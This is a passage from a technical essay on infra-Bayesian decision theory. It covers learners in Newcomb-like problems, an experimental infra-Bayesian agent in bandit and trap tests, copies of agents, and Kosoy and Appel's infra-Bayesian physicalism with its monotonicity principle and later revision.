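This covers even the full-box problem with a perfect predictor. The agent has four policies, which pay $100, $100, $0 and $1 in the earlier version with small prizes. If it commits to each policy for one episode, it sees these payoffs and can choose one of the best policies after that. It learns directly how outcomes depend on policies, so it never needs to prove a prediction false. Pseudocausality matters for agents that represent the predictor through environments that react only to acts, as in Gelb's model.

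The number of policies grows very quickly with the length of an episode, which limits this approach. Kosoy's bound doesn't depend on that number, but it requires a small set of parameters that determines the results of all the policies, and the agent still has to find the best policy. Agents in robust Markov decision processes can use experience efficiently by assuming that the next state depends only on the current state and action. That assumption rules out a predictor whose prediction the agent can't observe, so the √T bound for those processes doesn't apply to Gelb's model.

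Predictions that reach across episodes cause a different problem. Suppose a predictor fills the opaque box only if the agent would take one box in each of the next 100 rounds. If the agent treats each round as a separate decision, a model that covers this predictor must allow the box to be full or empty whatever the agent does in that round. Taking both boxes then guarantees the most, $1,000. The agent can have no regret by this standard while missing $1,000,000 a round. It could avoid this by treating longer blocks of rounds as episodes, but it would have to know how far ahead the predictor looks.

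### Ordinary learners in Newcomb's problem

In 2021, Bell and colleagues showed how a standard learning method fails when a predictor responds to the policy. A value-based learner estimates the value of each act from the rewards that followed it, and increasingly chooses the act with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it takes is best given that the agent follows that policy.

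In their version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing yields 5 more than one-boxing under any fixed policy, so the learner moves towards two-boxing. As it does so, the predictor fills the box less often. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which yields 5, while always taking one box would yield 10.

The learner mistakenly compares acts under its current policy instead of comparing policies. An agent could correct this mistake without infra-Bayesian theory by following each of several policies for a while and comparing their average rewards. Infra-Bayesian agents avoid the mistake too, because they evaluate whole policies.

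### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues describe their program as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no state carried over between rounds.

The agent's belief is in principle an infinite set of a-measures, but the program stores only its corners, since mixtures never change a worst case. The raw update maps mixtures to mixtures, so it creates no new corners and the program can update each stored a-measure separately. In each round, the program finds the worst value of each policy on a finite list, picks the policy whose worst value is highest, acts and updates.

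As a check, the researchers gave the infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure that averaged over the same hypotheses as an ordinary Bayesian agent. In four two-armed bandit problems, the two agents made identical choices when they used the same random numbers. The theory requires this, because with one a-measure there is no worst case to look for. The result is therefore evidence that the code is correct, but it doesn't show that the approach is useful.

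In another experiment, the chance of a reward could change every round, but it always lay between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 a round. At worst, the chance is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.4 for arm 2, and the agent then averages 0.3 less a round than it would with arm 1. An agent that always chooses arm 1 can average 0.5 less a round than it would with arm 2.

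Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and arm 1 is better under some of those combinations. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pick arm 2, since the average chances are then 0.5 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2. The experiment therefore shows that a badly chosen prior can do harm, but not that Bayesian agents generally do worse here. The infra-Bayesian agent does not learn anything and stays with arm 2 even if arm 1 has given higher rewards for a long time, because its hypothesis allows arm 1 to get worse at any moment.

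The Newcomb experiment used a transparent box with $1 and an opaque box with $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy a predicts one-boxing with probability

q = p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

The opaque box adds 10q to the expected reward whichever act the agent takes, and two-boxing adds another dollar with probability 1 − p. The expected reward is therefore

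10q + 1 − p = 11 − 10a + p(20a − 11).

The agent should always take one box if 20a is greater than 11, because the reward then rises with p, and always take both if 20a is less than 11. The threshold is a = 0.55, where every policy yields $5.50. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.5005.

The simulated agent chose the best policy on both sides of the switch. But the program gave it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the rule connecting its policy to the prediction. The researchers say there is nothing to learn in this setting. There is also no Knightian uncertainty, so any program that maximised the formula above over p would behave the same way. The same is true of Death in Damascus and a coordination game, where they report that the method also finds the best policies. The experiment doesn't test Gelb's theorem. A test would require an agent that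 is uncertain what kind of predictor it faces and has to find out by playing.

The trap experiment described earlier, in which the better-paying arm carried a small chance of losing 1,000 in risky worlds, did involve learning. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of 9.6, compared with 609.6 for a Bayesian agent that gave the risk a probability of only 1%.

The figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm had a 1% chance of disaster, so its expected reward was 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the safer arm's 0.3. In risky worlds, the median regrets therefore correspond to one pull of the trapped arm in 100 rounds by the infra-Bayesian agent and about 63 by the misinformed Bayesian. A disaster occurred in 4% of the infra-Bayesian agent's runs and in 65% of the Bayesian's. A Bayesian agent that used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random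 from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if it were true, did little better, with a median regret of 595.2.

The outcome depends heavily on the Bayesian agent's prior. If x is the probability that the world is risky, the higher-reward arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10x, which is below 0.3 when x is above 4%. A Bayesian who started with a probability of 10% would therefore also learn to avoid that arm, and would give up about as much reward in safe worlds as the infra-Bayesian agent did. In this experiment the worst-case rule has much the same effect as a moderately cautious prior, with the advantage that the designer doesn't have to work out the threshold.

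Aryal and colleagues also measure regret against the best policy for the actual world, whereas the theory measures it against the best guarantee. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret of 39.6 in mostly safe worlds therefore comes from having a hypothesis that leaves the risk unspecified, not from failing to learn that hypothesis. More rounds would not reduce this regret, because an agent that avoids the higher-reward arm gets no evidence about whether that arm is safe.

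## Dependence through copies and shared computations

A predictor makes the world depend on the agent's policy by modelling the agent. The same dependence can arise without a predictor if the agent's program runs in more than one place, because every copy follows the same policy.

### A population of copying robots

Kosoy considers a population of robots that all run the same learning program, in an environment that can copy a robot along with its memories. We can picture one of her examples as a building with warm and cold rooms, where the robots repeat two steps. First, each robot goes to a warm or a cold room with equal probability. Then it presses one of two buttons. Button A copies the robot if it is in a warm room, and button B copies it if it is in a cold one. Neither button moves the robot.

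Out of 1,000 robots, about 500 draw a warm room. If all of them press A, about 1,000 robots then remember a warm room and 500 remember a cold one. If all of them press B, the numbers are reversed. A robot picked at random from a much later population remembers a warm room from about two thirds of its draws if the robots always press A, and from about one third if they always press B. Because the draw comes before the press, an ordinary environment would have to give it the same probability whichever button the robot presses, but copying makes this environment Newcomb-like.

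Copying alone is not a problem for a Bayesian. Suppose the robots have no choices. At each step, a robot in state 0 moves to state 1, and a robot in state 1 becomes two robots, one in each state. The share of robots that remember starting with 0, 1, 1 is 1/2 after two steps, then 2/3, 3/5 and 5/8, and approaches about 0.618. Kosoy notes that with no choices and finitely many states, one ordinary hypothesis can describe the long-run frequencies. When the robots do have choices, the frequencies depend on the policy.

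Her infra-Bayesian hypothesis for such a population works as follows.

1. Murphy picks a time n and guesses the robots' policy up to that time.
2. The environment simulates a population that follows the guessed policy until time n.
3. It picks one robot at random from that population and shows the agent that robot's observations, one at a time.
4. If the agent departs from the guessed policy, it goes to Nirvana. It also goes there after time n. Nirvana gives a reward of 1 at every step.

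Suppose a warm room is worth 1 and a cold room 0. If the agent always presses A and Murphy guesses B, the agent goes to Nirvana at its first press, so Murphy does better to guess A. Murphy also prefers a late stopping time, because with a discount factor of 0.99, stopping after 10 steps leaves 90% of the weight in Nirvana, while stopping after 1,000 leaves almost none. Always pressing A is therefore worth about 2/3 and always pressing B about 1/3, so the agent presses A. An agent that considered only the buttons' physical effects would be indifferent, because neither button changes any robot's room.

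This hypothesis fits what a randomly chosen robot has seen at any time, so if it is learnable, a typical robot will eventually perform well according to it. Each robot then maximises the expected reward of a random member of a late population, which is the population's average utility. This happens even if the robots don't care about one another. Kosoy expects this average to be the highest any policy could achieve, but she has not proved it. The average is a questionable measure of how well the robots are doing, since button A raises it without making any robot warmer.

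Kosoy argues that the same reasoning works for any fixed way of weighting the robots. For example, if copies shared the weight of their original, the two buttons would be equally good. She concludes that a theory of rational belief doesn't have to settle how to count minds.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.9 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the agent plays against an exact copy of itself that receives the same observations. Murphy guesses the policy they share, and the copy follows that guess. If the agent departs from the guess, it goes to Nirvana.

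| Agent's policy | Guess: cooperate | Guess: defect | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.6 | Nirvana | 0.6 |
| Defect | Nirvana | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The agent cooperates, for the same reason that it takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

The result changes if the players first see a label, 1 or 2, and the agent is certain that it will be player 1. Murphy can then guess a policy that cooperates as player 1 and defects as player 2. If the agent cooperates, it gets 0 and can't prove the guess wrong, because it never plays as player 2. Defecting guarantees 0.3, so the agent defects against its own copy. This problem is not pseudocausal, and the agent fails as it does in the full-box problem.

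Kosoy's random choice of a robot fixes this. If the agent is equally likely to be either player, it contradicts that guess half the time. With Nirvana worth 1, always cooperating is then worth at least ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. Every other policy has a worst-case value of 0.45 or less, so the agent cooperates.

### Physical states and the programs they run

In both examples, the designer tells the agent where its copies are. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) sets out a theory in which the agent infers this from a description of the physical world.

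Kosoy and Appel had a broader reason for wanting such a theory. An ordinary hypothesis predicts the agent's observations, such as the pixels of a camera, but the laws of physics describe fields and particles, so the hypothesis needs complicated "bridge rules" to translate between them. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this makes some absurd hypotheses look simple. If someone throws a towel over a robot's camera, the robot may take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the camera's pixels go black. That condition is simple in terms of the robot's observations but very complicated in terms of particles. A physicalist agent instead knows its own source code, and looks for where in the universe that code runs and what inputs it receives there.

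The set Γ contains computational universes, each of which assigns an output to every program on a finite list. Most of these assignments are false, but an agent that hasn't run the programs might consider them possible. The set Φ contains physical states, each of which is a complete history of the physical world. A hypothesis Θ is a supracontribution over pairs (y, x), where y is a computational universe and x is a physical state. At least one member of Θ must be a full probability distribution.

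The bridge transform turns Θ into a supracontribution over triples (y, α, x). The new element α is a set of computational universes, namely those that the physical facts leave open. If every member of α gives a program the same output, the physical world runs that program. If the members disagree about its output, the world does not fully run it. A contribution θ belongs to the transform if it meets two conditions:

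- It gives weight to a triple (y, α, x) only if y is in α.
- Take any function s from Γ to Γ and replace y by s(y) in every triple. Delete the weight of triples in which s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ, whichever function s we chose.

The second condition means that if we change the outputs of programs in any way consistent with the facts that physics has fixed, the original hypothesis still allows the result.

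In a toy example, the universe contains one program and one lamp. The program outputs 0 or 1, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about which. The two physical states are "lamp on" and "lamp off". The table gives three hypotheses about how the lamp depends on the output.

| Hypothesis | Chance of "on" if output is 0 | Chance of "on" if output is 1 | Highest probability that the program isn't running |
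|---|---|---|---|
| Wired | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Partly connected | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Unconnected | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the wired universe, suppose the output is 0, the lamp is off and α contains both outputs. Changing the output to 1 gives "output 1, lamp off", which the hypothesis rules out. So α can contain only the actual output, and the program must be running.

In the partly connected universe, the two distributions for the lamp overlap by 0.3 for "on" and 0.1 for "off". The total overlap of 0.4 is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the program outputs, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6. Kosoy and Appel prove that the highest probability that such a program isn't running is always 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

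The method requires Knightian uncertainty about the outputs. Kosoy says that with a single probability distribution, the transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. To determine whether the world runs a program, the agent must be able to compare how the world would look under different outputs.

### Supposing an output for one's own program

The list of programs includes the agent's own, with one output for each history it might receive. To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the contributions in which its program outputs what π prescribes. The loss of π is

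max over the remaining θ of Σ θ(y, α, x) L(y, α),

where L is the loss function. If the agent has a prior over several hypotheses, it transforms each one, drops the physical states and averages the results before making this restriction.

Suppose the program in the toy universe is the agent itself. Its loss is 1 if it doesn't run, 0.5 if it runs and outputs 0, and 0.2 if it runs and outputs 1.

| Hypothesis | Loss of outputting 0 | Loss of outputting 1 |
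|---|---|---|
| Wired | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Partly connected | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52 |
| Unconnected | 1 | 1 |

The agent outputs 1. The unconnected hypothesis doesn't affect its choice, so in practice the agent chooses for the worlds in which it probably exists.

The loss depends on programs and their outputs, but not directly on the lamp. Kosoy and Appel adopt computationalism, the view that value belongs to computations and not to the matter that runs them. On this view, a simulated tree is as good as a real one. An agent that wants paperclips must want the universe to run computations that simulate a world containing paperclips.

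Kosoy and Appel also restrict which copies the agent controls. If someone runs the program with false memories, the agent assumes nothing about what that copy does. It takes responsibility only for histories that the universe has run from the beginning, with the agent's own choices at each step. Otherwise the agent could never trust its memory or learn from it. Kosoy and Appel call this definition tentative. Their one result in its favour is that a policy's evaluation doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes after histories it could not have produced.

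### What this changes for predictors and copies

A physicalist hypothesis has no separate prediction for Murphy to choose, whereas an environment with a predicted policy written into it does. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor runs the agent's program, so the opaque box is full in exactly those computational universes where the program outputs "one box". Once we suppose what the program outputs, both the prediction and the agent's act are fixed, and so are both players' moves in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. This supplies part of what Filan found missing, because the hypothesis contains the computation that the agent and the predictor share.

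The number of copies has no effect, and Kosoy argued on AXRP that it isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but one computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors is harder to count. For a physicalist, a universe either runs the program on a given history or it doesn't. The theory therefore disagrees with the average-utility treatment of the robots. In a large population, robots with warm and cold memories exist whichever button they press, so making more copies of one kind changes nothing.

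Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) states that physicalist agents use functional decision theory. This describes the design well, but the theorems don't yet prove it for problems with predictors. Kosoy and Appel prove that if the belief function is causal, a physicalist agent gives every policy the same loss as an ordinary infra-Bayesian agent does. They extend this result to agents that can run programs on a computer, as long as those programs don't depend on the agent's own choices.

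The two calculations can disagree for pseudocausal problems because a selfish agent may count a predictor's simulation as one of its own experiences. In Kosoy and Appel's loss function for selfish agents, the best-off copy determines the loss, and a copy whose history ends early counts as having the worst possible future.

The full-box problem shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program as if it saw a full box. If the program takes both boxes, the real box is empty, but the program has still been run on a full one. If the reward depends on the act itself, the simulated copy counts as winning $101. That is more than the $100 from one-boxing, so the agent takes both boxes and actually gets $1. If the reward instead depends on what the agent sees afterwards, and the predictor stops the simulation before then, the simulated copy counts as having the worst possible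 future. Two-boxing is then worth only the real copy's $1, so the agent takes one box. Kosoy and Appel suggest using this effect of stopped simulations to extend their theorem to some pseudocausal problems, but leave that for future work.

Kosoy said on AXRP that ordinary infra-Bayesian theory already handles predictors without physicalism, which adds something more like a better prior. Physicalism matters most for questions about an agent's place in the universe, such as how the agent should reason about its own existence or about agents in other universes.

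### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't. In the unconnected universe, the probability that the program isn't running can be as high as 1, but it can also be 0. Kosoy and Appel prove in general that if a contribution is in the transform, so is any version of it in which the world runs more programs. They reason that a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. As far as the agent knows, some structure below the level of quantum fields could be running any program.

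This limits what the agent can want. Suppose it assigns a loss of 0.9 if the universe runs a simulation of a person in agony, and 0.5 if it doesn't. Murphy can always choose a case in which the simulation is running, so the agent expects a loss of 0.9 whatever it does and gains nothing by trying to prevent the simulation. Kosoy and Appel prove that any loss function leads to the same choices as one that never rises when the universe runs more computations. They call the restriction to such loss functions the monotonicity principle.

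Kosoy illustrated the principle with a selfish agent whose only possible experiences are being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent must consider having both experiences at least as good as having only one, and having only one at least as good as having neither. It may prefer red to green, but it can't regard either experience as worse than having neither.

Death is therefore the worst outcome for any selfish agent of this kind, and creating another copy of it can never do harm on balance. For agents that care about the world, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they value, and adding a disconnected world can never be bad. Most people think some lives and some worlds would be worse than none. When a reader asked how the theory could then describe humans, Kosoy replied that she didn't know. About a year after the essay appeared, she called this conflict with human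 preferences the strongest objection to the theory.

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses. The first, which they found most plausible, is that humans may not be perfect physicalists. The second is that the formalism may be wrong. The third is that an agent may never be certain that death is the end, and so may rank dying above the worst outcome because of possible afterlives. The fourth is that perhaps we should accept the principle and its consequences. The third response seems weak, since someone who wants to prevent a life of agony isn't usually motivated by what might follow death.

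### Removing the principle

Kosoy later devised a version without the monotonicity principle, and Ogren wrote it up with proofs. In this version, an acceptable belief about computations is called a computationalist hypothesis. It is a supracontribution over pairs (y, α) that meets the same two conditions as before, except that the result of changing y must belong to the hypothesis itself. An agent with such a belief can't be confident of a program's output unless the universe runs the program, but it can be confident that a program isn't running.

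Ogren obtains such a hypothesis from a description of physics using what the essay calls the conservative bridge transform. This transform starts with the original one, keeps only the contributions in which the world runs as little as the hypothesis allows, and then adds the contributions needed to meet the conditions again. This amounts to assuming that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis requires it to.

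| Hypothesis about the lamp | Probability that the program runs, original transform | Probability that the program runs, conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Wired | 1 | 1 |
| Partly connected | From 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 |
| Unconnected | From 0 to 1 | 0 |

If this program simulates a person in agony, the agent's expected loss is now 0.9 in the wired universe, 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 in the partly connected one, and 0.5 in the unconnected one. The agent can therefore prefer a universe that doesn't run the program. A selfish agent also no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

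*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proves that the conservative transform always produces a computationalist hypothesis and can produce every such hypothesis. Applying the transform a second time changes nothing, and mixtures of computationalist hypotheses are also computationalist.

Under the original transform, narrowing a belief never adds a possibility to the result. The revision gives up this useful property. Consider one program and a universe with only one physical state. If the agent knows nothing about the program's output, the conservative transform makes it certain that the program isn't running, and so that physics and computation are unconnected. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it becomes certain that the program is running, which it had ruled out. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. Kosoy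 still thinks the old principle reflects a real limit, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't.

Some results also depend on the old version. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the theory to quantum physics and relies on the monotonicity principle in several proofs. It calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". Ogren leaves open how removing the principle would affect this interpretation.

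Neither version has a theory of learning comparable to the regret bounds for bandits. Kosoy said on AXRP that the 2021 essay proved no such bounds, though she expected simple ones to hold. If an agent could find out which universe it was in by running an experiment with almost no loss, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Ogren calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap.

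Kosoy has since proposed a definition of learning for physicalist agents, in which the agent learns about mathematics before it acts. During a training phase, it runs programs on a simulator, then writes the program that will control its behaviour. It ignores the side effects of these experiments, because considering them could stop it from experimenting enough to learn. Kosoy conjectures that if a predictor responds smoothly to such an agent's probabilities, the agent's behaviour will approach what functional decision theory recommends over many rounds.
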